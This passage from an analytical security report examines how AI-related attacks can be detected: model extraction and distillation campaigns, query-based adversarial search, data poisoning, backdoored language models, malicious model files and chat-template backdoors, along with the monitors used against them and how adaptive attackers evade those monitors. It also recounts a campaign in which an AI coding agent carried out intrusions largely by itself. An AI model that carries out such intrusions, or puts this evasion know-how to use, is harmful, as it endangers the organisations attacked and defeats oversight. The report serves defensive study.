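Hirschberg (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS for AI Agent Attack Detection*, also excludes attack staging from runtime detection, but for a different reason. Hirschberg is the chief technology officer of ARMO, which sells runtime security for cloud systems. He sorts ATLAS techniques by whether the evidence for them appears in the system's behaviour while it runs, in its configuration, or in the model's history before it runs. He puts staging in the last group, describes it as happening "at training time", and argues that the attack has already happened by the time a company loads the model.

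Crone's reason is where preparation happens, and Hirschberg's is when it happens. Each explains some staging techniques, but neither explains the whole tactic. An attacker can build a proxy years after the target went into service, so timing does not explain why that step is hidden. An intruder can poison a model inside the victim's training systems, so not all staging happens on the attacker's side. LAMEHUG's requests to Qwen fit neither explanation, because they came from the victim's computer during the attack.

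The vendors also disagree about Resource Development. ARMO's Hirschberg counts the publication of a poisoned agent tool as detectable at runtime because the tool makes unusual requests to the operating system when it runs. But those requests are evidence that the victim ran the tool, which MITRE lists separately as Poisoned AI Agent Tool, a form of User Execution. Runtime defences still can't detect the upload itself. Expel's zero is more accurate here, since ARMO counts the earlier technique as detectable when only the later one is.

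However, ARMO's exclusion of staging conflicts with its own mapping when staging involves copying a model. Hirschberg lists Exfiltration via AI Inference API, which includes extracting a model through queries, as something a runtime defence can recognise from unusual volumes or patterns. The defence can recognise the same queries when an attacker uses them for staging.

### What a model provider can see

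When an attacker uses a commercial AI model to prepare an attack on another company, the preparation is live traffic for the model's provider. The prompts pass through the provider's filters and into its logs, and the provider can apply the same runtime defences to them as to any other prompts, including inline controls.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives the largest set of examples here. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, after finding them through automated safeguards and investigations by its threat intelligence team. The researchers chose these accounts from among those banned in that period because the records had enough detail to identify the attackers' techniques.

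The researchers summarised what each account's user had done, extracted the techniques from each summary and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics in ATT&CK's Enterprise matrix. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up points for the user's profile, the model's contribution to the harm and the actual or potential impact.

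The most common technique was Develop Capabilities, a preparatory one that ATT&CK files under Resource Development. The users of 574 of the 832 accounts (69%) sought the model's help with it, and 560 of them were developing malware. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used the model for Lateral Movement, which comes after a break-in. ATLAS has its own Develop Capabilities entry, which refers to the ATT&CK one and is in a column that Expel counts as zero.

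Between the first and second halves of the year, Develop Capabilities fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%, while Account Discovery (finding out which accounts exist on a system) rose by 8.9%. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter write-up of the same study, interprets this as attackers using AI at later stages of their operations. The share of accounts with a risk score of medium or higher rose from 33% to 56%, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of that rise.

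The study also includes GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group whose espionage campaign against several countries the company disclosed in November 2025. The group ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on its own machine with standard security-testing tools. The agent carried out reconnaissance, break-ins and theft largely by itself. To the organisations that the group was researching, this was activity on an attacker's machine, as in premise 1. But the agent relied on a model that Anthropic hosts, so a third party was receiving the prompts.

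#### How much the study supports

The figures show that a provider can observe preparation, but not how often it does. The sample contains only accounts that Anthropic caught, so it leaves out attackers whom Anthropic missed and those who used other companies' models or none at all. The requirement for detailed records also skews the sample towards users who did a lot with Claude. The 69% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of all attackers who develop malware with AI, and still less of the share of such preparation that Anthropic detects.

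The study also does not establish that Anthropic detected these users because of their preparation. The median account used 16 techniques, so a different activity may have drawn attention to it. For example, someone who wrote malware in March and stole data in April may have been noticed only in April, and the malware found in the logs afterwards. That would still be evidence that the preparation left a record, but not that a defence recognised it at the time.

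The study concerns attacks that use AI, mostly against ordinary computer systems, whereas ATLAS mainly covers attacks on AI. A provider should have the same kind of visibility into ATLAS techniques when an attacker uses its hosted model to write malicious prompts, commands or documents for retrieval. It cannot see an attacker training a proxy model on their own hardware. The study's classifications rest on Anthropic's summaries of private conversations, so outsiders cannot check them against the conversations themselves.

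#### From the provider to the target

Even a provider that recognises preparation may not know whom to warn. Guru and colleagues discuss a user with clear malicious intent who develops working malware before there is any known victim, and they want Anthropic's detection systems to catch such cases early. The provider can still protect the eventual target, without warning it, by refusing the request or banning the account. Anthropic has also introduced safeguards on its most capable models that block requests for prohibited work, such as developing ransomware, as they arrive.

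Anthropic shares technical indicators and descriptions of attackers' methods with partners in government and industry, so some information may reach targets indirectly. Expel does not get this information through the integration with Anthropic that Crone describes, which carries records of how a customer's own employees use Claude. Expel cannot read an attacker's conversations with Claude, because they are in other accounts.

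Attackers can also avoid the provider. MITRE describes attackers who run open models on their own machines, including versions with the safety training removed. Others hide among a reseller's customers. Third-party visibility is still an exception to Expel's argument, but it depends on how the attacker chooses to access a model.

### How ATT&CK handles the same problem

Expel's reasoning resembles the convention behind ATT&CK's PRE label, which treats Reconnaissance and Resource Development as work outside the victim's environment. A vendor used to ATT&CK could easily apply the same assumption to ATLAS.

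The convention gives Expel only limited support. Of the 24 ATLAS techniques in the three columns, nine refer to a counterpart in ATT&CK, five in Reconnaissance and four in Resource Development. Two of the nine are Active Scanning and Search Victim-Owned Websites, so ATT&CK's own label does not fit every technique it covers. The phrase "outside the victim's environment" fairly describes most preparation, but not every entry.

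None of the six staging techniques has a counterpart in ATT&CK, so there is no precedent in ATT&CK for treating the staging column as pre-compromise. LAMEHUG's command generation would not be pre-compromise as ATT&CK uses the term, because the attackers had already gained access.

The detectability field in the old PRE-ATT&CK catalogue handled the question better. Such a field could separate Active Scanning from reading journal articles, although both are Reconnaissance. It would still be too coarse for techniques such as Verify Attack, whose detectability depends on whether the attacker tests on a live system or an offline copy.

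A company may still be able to hinder a technique that nobody can detect. MITRE recommends that companies publish less technical information about the AI in their products, and less about their locations, researchers and departments where that would reveal technical details. It also recommends limiting the release of data, model designs and trained models that match those in production. These measures can make an attacker's proxy less accurate even if nobody learns that the attacker built one. But they are mostly decisions about what to publish, so a monitoring service like Expel's would not count them as coverage.

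### The weaker claim that survives

Expel's claim is true if it means that a security team reading only its own organisation's records cannot detect preparation carried out wholly elsewhere, however good its vendor's software is. That version covers all forms of ten of the 24 techniques and at least one form of twelve others. But it applies only to attacker-side preparation, and the three columns also contain target-touching preparation and, in the case of staging, steps taken in the middle of an attack.

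Crone deserves credit for naming the three missing tactics as well as the other 13 in a post that advertises a product. The post also gives a reason for the gap that is specific enough for others to test. It limits the conclusion to what a team can detect "from your environment", so a model provider might be able to see more. Customers can look up the labels on Expel's detections in their own accounts.

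Expel's error is to classify whole tactics as undetectable rather than assess each technique. It could mark Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts as out of reach, Active Scanning as detectable if Expel receives the customer's network and email records, and Verify Attack as detectable only when the attacker tests on a system that the customer monitors. Verify Attack might be the most useful line in the coverage map for a customer that runs its own models, but Expel currently reports zero coverage for it and presents that as something no vendor could improve.

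## Preparation that queries the target

Preparation that queries a live system meets the conditions of channel and timing if the company records the queries, so detection depends mainly on contrast. Three activities that ATLAS files under AI Attack Staging can involve such queries: copying a model from its answers, searching for an adversarial input by trial and error, and testing a finished attack. Copying and searching can take hundreds of thousands of queries, while testing may take only one, which greatly affects what a defence can do.

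### Copying a model from its answers

Model extraction means copying a model through its query interface. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes how an attacker does this in rounds. The attacker first trains a substitute model on the target's answers to a few realistic inputs. In each later round, the attacker uses the substitute to generate artificial inputs that should reveal more about the target, sends them to the target, and retrains the substitute on the larger set. The rounds continue until the attacker runs out of queries or is satisfied with the copy. Starting with ten images of each handwritten digit and sending 102,400 queries, the researchers built a substitute that agreed with the target on 97.9% of test images.

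How closely a copy must match the target depends on what it is for. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) distinguishes accuracy extraction, which reproduces the target's answers on natural inputs, from fidelity extraction, which reproduces them even on adversarial inputs (inputs altered to make a model fail). Accuracy is enough for someone who wants a cheap replacement for the target, but an attacker who wants to practise attacks on the copy needs fidelity.

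Distillation means training one language model on another's answers. Developers use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models.

The target's log contains all of the attacker's inputs, along with the account, the time and the answer. For an image classifier, the inputs are ordinary pictures at first and artificial ones later. For a language model, each prompt may look like a normal customer's, and only the number of prompts on a few subjects is unusual.

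### Searching for an adversarial input

Some forms of Black-Box Optimization start from the original picture and push it towards the wrong label. Others start from a picture that already has the wrong label and move it towards the original, checking at each step that the label stays wrong. The search is easier if the model returns a confidence score with each label, but it also works with labels alone.

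In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner ran two labels-only attacks against a classifier of small colour images. The Boundary Attack, which follows the border between two labels, took 14,720 queries on average. NES, which samples many nearby images to estimate which direction to move in, took 325,200.

These searches fill the target's log with the nearly identical pictures described earlier. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found in *Blacklight* that the difference between consecutive attack queries was 20 to 380 times smaller than the difference between two randomly chosen ordinary images.

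MITRE lists Craft Adversarial Data, the parent technique, only for predictive AI, but trial and error on a language model leaves a similar record. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical program that sends a customer support agent 10,000 slightly different prompts, each asking it to complete a sentence from a confidential tax audit. The program is meant to steal information rather than prepare for an attack, but the defender could detect it in the same way, by counting the characters that differ between consecutive prompts.

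### Verifying a finished attack

When an attacker tests a finished attack on the live model, the log records the adversarial input and the model's wrong answer, but nothing marks the answer as wrong. The test also takes too few queries to form a pattern.

The record can still be useful later. MITRE notes that an attacker may verify an attack once and then use it against many devices that run copies of the same model. If those devices keep no central log, the test query may be the only trace the model's owner receives. An investigator who has the malicious input can search the old logs for it and find which account sent it first.

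### Detecting an attack across many queries

A filter that examines one request at a time cannot detect a pattern spread across thousands of requests. Defences against the first two kinds of preparation therefore store past queries, measure how similar they are or how unnaturally they are distributed, and raise an alarm when the measure crosses a threshold. Three early designs, all tested on image classifiers, differ in what they measure and whose queries they compare.

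PRADA examines one client at a time. For each new image, it calculates the distance to the nearest earlier image that the model put in the same class. Juuti and colleagues expected an honest client's distances to roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, because distances between random points in a bounded space do. An attacker who generates artificial inputs controls the distances, which produces spikes in the distribution. Once a client has sent 100 queries, PRADA removes outliers and applies the Shapiro-Wilk test of normality, which gives a value between 0 and 1. It raises an alarm if the value is too low.

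On the digit classifier, PRADA detected two attacks after 120 to 140 queries and a third after 5,560, with no false alarms. On a traffic-sign classifier, a threshold that produced no false alarms missed one of the researchers' new attacks. A stricter threshold caught that attack after 440 queries but raised many false alarms on queries from a simulated self-driving car, which photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. *D-ADD* (2025) found that PRADA fails to separate some later extraction attacks, including KnockoffNets, from harmless use.

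Chen and colleagues also keep a history for each account, but they use it to detect the search for an adversarial input. A neural network converts each image into a short list of numbers, and images that look alike get similar lists. The detector then averages the distance from the new image to its 50 nearest neighbours in the account's history. If the average is too small, the detector raises an alarm, and the provider cancels the account and clears the history.

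The Boundary Attack set off 288 alarms on average and NES set off 6,377. Both attacks triggered about one alarm every 51 queries, which is nearly as fast as a detector that needs 50 neighbours can react. Both still succeeded every time, but the defence makes them harder to carry out because the attacker needs a new account after each alarm.

The researchers set the threshold so that one in 1,000 ordinary training images would trigger an alarm if the images arrived in random order. They acknowledge that a real service might need a lower rate. If a single alarm cancels an account, honest customers who send thousands of images could easily lose theirs.

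Blacklight compares each image with stored queries from all accounts. It rounds the pixel values, divides the image into overlapping segments and converts each segment into a hash, a short code that is impractical to reverse. It keeps 50 of these hashes as the image's fingerprint and flags any image that shares more than a set number of hashes with an earlier one. The fingerprints make this practical at scale, whereas comparing one large image directly with a million earlier ones took the researchers 23 minutes on a server.

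Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image tasks. It usually detected an attack within two to six queries, although the Boundary Attack took up to about 40. Blacklight rejects each flagged query instead of banning the account, so changing accounts does not help the attacker, and an honest customer flagged by mistake loses one request but keeps access to the service. Rejecting flagged queries reduced the attacks' success rate to zero.

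All three designs have to trade missed attacks against false alarms. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of such defences, so poor tuning is not the only cause of the trade-off. Adaptive attackers have also reduced the success of detectors that work across many queries.

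### Detecting extraction of language models

Detectors for language models have to compare meaning, because two prompts can serve the same purpose without sharing many words. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compare a window of 1,500 incoming prompts with batches of the same size from past harmless traffic. Their measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is in squared form:

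MMD² = average similarity within the new window + average similarity within the past batch − 2 × average similarity between the two

If both sets come from the same kind of traffic, the terms roughly cancel and the result is close to zero. The detector raises an alarm when the result is higher than 95% of the values from comparing harmless batches with each other. It doesn't need examples of attacks, which defenders rarely have.

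The detector flagged 0.3% of harmless windows and every window that consisted only of attack queries. It caught 93.7% of windows with 10% attack queries and 59% of those with 5%. Liu and colleagues also adapted PRADA to text. That version flagged 7.3% of harmless windows, 77.8% of windows with only attack queries, and 18.9% of those with 5% attack queries.

The false-alarm figures for these detectors are hard to compare because they use different units. Chen's 0.1% is a share of queries, PRADA's rates are shares of 50-query blocks, and Liu's 0.3% is a share of 1,500-query windows. A service with 15 million queries a day would have 10,000 such windows and about 30 false alarms a day. Each alarm would flag a window of 1,500 prompts rather than a particular account.

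The test was also easier than real use. For each pairing of an attack with normal traffic, the past and new harmless prompts came from the same dataset, whereas real customers' interests change from week to week. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, applied the same method to real chat traffic, with thresholds meant to give false alarms in 1% of weeks. The method gave false alarms in 11.6% of weeks and caught 60% of simulated campaigns that used mathematics questions, the easiest type to detect.

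Khilar's own monitor looks for groups of accounts. Each week, it summarises each account's topics, compares them with the previous month's traffic, and finds the group whose topics shift together most strongly. It raises an alarm if this group stands out more than the most coordinated groups in earlier weeks. Khilar simulated campaigns of 50 accounts, each with no more queries than a typical user. In 17 later weeks not used to design the monitor, it caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In the earlier development weeks, monitors that examined one account at a time caught almost none.

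Harmless users also coordinate, which limits what such a monitor can catch. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework, for example, or a company may run one script from several accounts. Khilar shows that if a harmless group indistinguishable from the campaign appears in a share π of weeks, a detector with a false-alarm rate of α can catch the campaign in at most α/π of weeks. If such a group appears in one week out of ten and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the detector can catch at most 10% of campaigns. Better software would not raise that limit unless the provider found another signal that separates harmless groups from campaigns.

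In one test, harmless accounts ran a standard set of mathematics questions through the model, as a customer evaluating it might. These accounts set off the alarm in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as real distillation did.

Campaigns are also harder to detect when they are a small share of accounts. The simulated campaigns made up 14% to 50% of the monitored accounts, but a 50-account campaign at a provider with 100,000 accounts would be only 0.05%. At shares of 2.5% or below, Khilar found no detector that combined an acceptable false-alarm rate with useful detection. The monitor still has some value, because campaigns that escaped every detector gained at most 42% as much capability as an easily detectable one. That figure comes from training a small model on 3,000 queries, so it may not hold for larger copies.

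Khilar's results also suggest combining query monitoring with other records. When the monitor started with a list of 30% of a campaign's accounts, it could identify 96% to 100% of the total, although this test assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size. Payment, network and device records could supply that list.

### Anthropic's account of the Claude campaigns

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic reports using records of this kind against the campaigns in which DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax allegedly copied Claude's abilities. Anthropic attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. Spread evenly over roughly 24,000 accounts, the total of 16 million would be about 670 exchanges per account, which is not many for a business customer.

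Some of the signals were in the prompts. Anthropic describes a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. It looks harmless on its own, but Anthropic says variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Other prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would be useful for training another model.

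The remaining signals came from outside the prompts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic attributed the campaigns to particular companies using IP addresses, request metadata and information about the servers involved. In some cases, other companies had observed the same actors. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

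All of this is Anthropic's own account, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reports as an accusation. Anthropic has not published the underlying records or how often it misses campaigns or raises false alarms. It also has an interest in the claim, because the three companies are competitors and the same post argues for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. The post is good evidence that a provider can find some large campaigns by combining prompts with account data, but it does not show what share of campaigns the provider finds.

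Providers can also look for copying afterwards. *Watermark Basins* (2026) concerns methods for testing a suspected copy for traces of the original. For example, a provider can put a hidden statistical pattern, or watermark, in its model's answers, and a model trained on those answers may reproduce it. A positive test could support a complaint or a lawsuit, but by then the copy already exists.

### What query limits can do

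With a limit of 500 queries a day, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes 20 days, but the limit has no effect on an attack that needs five. The table applies the same limit to the query counts above, assuming the attacker has one account.

| Activity | Queries | Time at 500 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying a finished attack | 5 | Less than a day |
| Boundary Attack, as measured by Chen and colleagues | 14,720 | About 29 days |
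| Copying a digit classifier, as done by Juuti and colleagues | 102,400 | About 205 days |
| NES, as measured by Chen and colleagues | 325,200 | About 650 days |

The delay is useful if, for example, it gives a detector more time to find the attack. The developer may also replace the model in the meantime, which would make the attacker's partial results less useful. If nobody is monitoring for attacks and the model stays the same, the limit only postpones the attack.

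With a limit of 500 queries a day per account, one account would take nearly 88 years to send the 16 million exchanges with Claude, but 24,000 accounts could send them in less than two days. MITRE therefore recommends monitoring for distributed requests, account rotation and stolen credentials alongside the limit. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* also suggests watching for accounts that repeatedly come close to their quota without exceeding it. An honest customer with a large regular job would do the same, so this signal is weak on its own.

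A lower limit would not stop the two kinds of attack that MITRE acknowledges as gaps: those that need few requests and those on an offline model. Even a limit of ten queries a day would allow the five queries in the example, and it would make most services useless to their customers.

### Attacks that reach the target once

An attacker can avoid querying the target during preparation altogether by doing all the trial and error on a proxy model and sending the target only the finished input. MITRE calls this Black-Box Transfer. Chen and colleagues call these attacks "zero-query" and state that their detector cannot catch them by definition, because there is no sequence of queries to find.

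An input that fools the proxy can fool the target even if the two models learned from different data. The usual explanation is that both models rely on similar features and have similar boundaries between classes, so a change that pushes a picture across the proxy's boundary is likely to push it across the target's too.

Attacks developed on a substitute don't always transfer to the target, though. With the substitute that took 102,400 queries to build, Juuti and colleagues made the target digit classifier give some wrong answer 87.7% of the time, but a particular wrong answer only 39.9% of the time. So it is easier for an attacker to have a stop sign misread as anything else than to have it misread as a speed limit.

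An attack also tends to transfer better when the substitute resembles the target. Juuti and colleagues paired substitutes and targets of five different designs, and in 19 of the 20 mismatched pairs the attack transferred less well than when the designs matched. Even among matching pairs, success ranged from 99.4% for the simplest design to 15.5% for the most complex. These experiments used small image classifiers, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Chen and colleagues consider transfer surprisingly effective, whereas Li and colleagues describe its success rates as low compared with attacks that query the target directly.

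The defender can still examine the finished input when it arrives. MITRE's adversarial input detection includes statistical tests, separate detection models and checks on whether the model's answers are consistent. All of these have to work from a single example, which Chen and colleagues say has proven difficult. If the attacker sends the same picture again, Blacklight can match it with the first, but the first may already have fooled the model.

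The defender can also make transfer less likely without detecting anything. Training the model on adversarial examples from several other models makes it more resistant, and Chen and colleagues recommend combining this training with their query detector. MITRE also suggests using several different models together, so that fooling one of them is not enough to decide the result.

Other defences may detect what happens after the model makes its mistake. For instance, a malicious file that gets past an AI malware detector still has to run on a computer to do damage, and the company's ordinary monitoring may record what it does.

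## Attacks planted before deployment that act afterwards

An attacker can also plant something harmful in an AI system while the developer is still building it, and leave it there until the system is in use. A defence can detect the attack at planting, when the attacker alters data, a model file or a tool, or at activation, when the alteration first changes what the system does. Months may separate the two stages, and they often happen on different companies' machines. A vendor that claims to detect data poisoning may mean either stage. The conditions of channel, timing and contrast have to hold for each separately.

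| What the attacker plants | Where | What activates it | Where the planting may show | Where the activation may show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Web pages, a dataset site or the developer's pipeline | Training, then usually a trigger in a prompt | Provenance records, data filters, pipeline logs | The model's output |
| Backdoor in the weights | A published model or the victim's registry | A trigger in the input | Registry logs, checksums, tests of the finished model | The input, the model's internal states, its output |
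| Malicious code in a model file | The same places | Loading the file | File scans, signatures | Programs and connections that the file starts |
| Altered prompt template in a model file | The same places | A phrase in the conversation | Comparison with the official template | The finished prompt, the output, tool calls |
| Poisoned agent tool | A tool registry or the tool maker's server | Connecting or calling the tool | Code review, comparison of versions | The tool's responses, mail and network logs |

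A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. An attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning the training data. An attacker who has a copy of the model can also edit its weights or train it further.

### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

Language models gain most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses text collected largely from the web. Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of this text, such as 0.1%. For a large model, an attacker would find it impractical to write and publish that much text.

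Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attack's success depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

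The team measured success by perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably broken. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents did not work. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Smaller experiments gave similar results for other behaviours. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German. Another, added during fine-tuning (later training on a smaller set of examples), made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In that experiment, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

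The study doesn't show that 250 web pages can make a commercial chatbot dangerous. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the researchers did not test whether more complex ones, such as an agent taking malicious actions in certain situations, need more documents. They also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the safety training developers do before release. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The fine-tuning result is closer to a real harm, but the attack requires access to the fine-tuning data, and getting that is harder than publishing a web page.

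### Provenance and filtering

A developer can filter the data for poison before training. A filter that removes improbable text would probably catch the documents in this study, because each contains hundreds of random tokens, but it would be much less effective against poison written in fluent sentences. Souly and colleagues also cite a method that teaches a model a response to a particular prompt without including that prompt in the training data, so searching the data for the prompt would find nothing.

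The near-constant number of documents needed also affects how good a filter has to be. If an attacker needs 250 documents to get through and the filter removes 90% of what the attacker publishes, the attacker has to publish 2,500. That is more work, but software can produce 2,500 web pages quickly.

Provenance records list where each dataset came from and every change to it. If they include a checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents), a developer can detect that a web page has changed since it was added to the dataset, for example because an attacker bought its expired domain. The records can't establish that the original page was harmless. After an incident, investigators can also use them to find out which models were trained on a bad source.

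Defenders have one advantage, as Souly and colleagues note, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model.

### Testing a finished model for triggers

A company that downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data, so it has to test the model instead. Ordinary tests of quality and safety are unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger.

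Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that created the backdoor, so the scanner prompts the model with the markers that normally structure a chat. This often makes the model reproduce fragments of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner then tests suspicious strings from these fragments.

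A real trigger is recognisable because the model processes it almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and because the output becomes much less random when the model switches to a fixed response. Part of a trigger often activates the backdoor too, so the scanner does not have to find the exact string. The scanner produces a ranked list of candidate triggers and needs no prior knowledge of what the backdoor does.

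Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The company's announcement reports a low false positive rate but gives no figure. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (87.8%) and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, zero false positives is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 20%, which would be a nuisance for a company that screens hundreds of models.

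The scanner works less reliably when the trigger leads to varied outputs. It reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. It also requires the model's weights, so customers who access a proprietary model over the internet cannot scan it.

Backdoors that respond to a subject or a tone may be even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test covered only the sampling step, not the whole scanner, but the later steps depend on the texts that sampling produces.

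Another method reads only the weights, without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that the method's top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. The method failed in all 16 cases against an adaptive attacker, who knew which part of the weights it examined and avoided leaving evidence there. The backdoor still worked in all eight models where the attacker filled that part with random noise. Detection rates measured against attackers who don't know about a scanner are therefore a poor guide to how it will perform once it is a well-known product.

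### Watching inputs and internal states

A runtime defence has a chance to detect the attack when somebody uses the trigger. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposed an early method for image classifiers. It relies on the fact that a typical trigger forces the same label whatever else is in the picture.

In the STRIP paper's example, the attacker adds a small square to 600 training images of handwritten digits and labels them all as 7. The trained model then classifies any digit with the square as a 7. STRIP checks an incoming image by blending many copies of it with different ordinary images and running the model on each blend. The labels vary when a clean 8 is blended with a 5, a 3 or a 0, but they are always 7 if the 8 has the square.

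STRIP measures this variation as entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives label i. Entropy is zero when the model gives one label a probability of 1, and highest when it gives all labels equal probability. If the average entropy over the blended copies is below a threshold, STRIP flags the original image.

Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on handwritten digits, small photographs of objects and traffic signs. With a threshold set to flag 1% of clean images, it missed fewer than 1% of the images with a trigger. At that rate, a service that receives a million clean images a day would wrongly flag 10,000 of them. Each check also requires many runs of the model. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) later showed that an attacker can retrain the model so that clean and triggered images have similar entropy, and the threshold no longer separates them.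 STRIP also cannot be applied directly to chatbots, because they do not choose their answers from a short list of labels.

How easily a defence can spot a language model's backdoor trigger depends on the trigger's form. *Lethe* (2025) distinguishes three kinds: one fixed string, several strings that must all be present, and a topic, sentence structure or style. An odd string can stand out in a prompt, but *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes research moving towards triggers that blend in with legitimate text.

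A backdoor is hard to block completely even when its trigger is known. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also activated the backdoors in two models of about 7 billion parameters. A blocklist containing only the planted trigger would miss those words.

Defenders can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple classifiers that used these numbers to detect triggered cases in deliberately backdoored models, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen triggered case higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A buyer cannot work out from it how many false alarms to expect at a particular threshold.

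*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that triggered prompts could be distinguished almost perfectly from normal ones in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters whose backdoor changed the output language. But the internal features that revealed the trigger did not always control the behaviour, so switching them off might not disable the backdoor.

In the two models from the pruning study, a harmful request with the trigger produced activations close to those of a harmless request. A monitor trained to recognise harmful requests could therefore miss it, though one trained to recognise the trigger's own effects might still catch it. All these results come from backdoors that researchers planted themselves. Only someone who runs the model can read its activations, so a company that rents access depends on the provider to monitor them.

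### Malicious code in model files

Some model file formats, such as Python's pickle, can include code that runs as soon as a program opens the file. The attacker plants the code when altering or publishing the file, and the victim activates it by loading the model, possibly before any customer has used the model. MITRE grades embedded malware as Realized and the poisoning of a model's weights as only Demonstrated.

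Scanners look for dangerous instructions in the model file without running it. This is ordinary malware detection, which Microsoft recommends as the first line of defence against tampered code. It does not detect a backdoor in the weights, because weights are only numbers. If a scanner misses the code, the company's existing monitoring may still record an unexpected program or network connection when the model loads. A prompt filter cannot detect the code at that point, because the model has not yet received a prompt.

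Checksums and digital signatures show whether a file has changed since somebody approved it. They would reveal that an intruder had swapped a model in a company's registry, unless the intruder could also replace the stored checksum or sign the new file. They do not protect against a file that was already malicious when its publisher signed it.

Checksums are also less useful when the company gets the file from someone other than the original developer. According to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), developers typically release full-size weights, and volunteers convert them into the compressed files that people run. An honest conversion also changes the checksum, so a mismatch with the developer's original doesn't show that anyone tampered with the file.

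### Altered prompt templates

Many model files also contain a chat template, a short program that arranges the user's messages and the operator's instructions into the format the model expects. It runs every time the model answers. Fogel and colleagues showed that an attacker can add a few lines that insert a hidden instruction when the latest message contains a certain phrase. The weights stay the same, and without the phrase the model receives the same prompt as it would from the original template. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack. MITRE added this method to ATLAS in July 2026 as Modify Prompt Construction Logic.

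In one experiment, the phrase was "please answer precisely" and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but incorrect answers. Average accuracy on factual questions across eighteen models fell from 90% to 15% when the phrase was present. Neither the phrase nor the altered template had much effect alone.

The researchers uploaded altered files to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, and its automated scans raised no warnings. The scans check for malware and unsafe file contents, but the added lines are ordinary template code.

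An input filter that checks the user's message before the template runs can't detect the hidden instruction. Defences that change the prompt did little better in tests with agents. With one model, adding an instruction to ignore injected instructions reduced the attack's success rate from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed every legitimate task.

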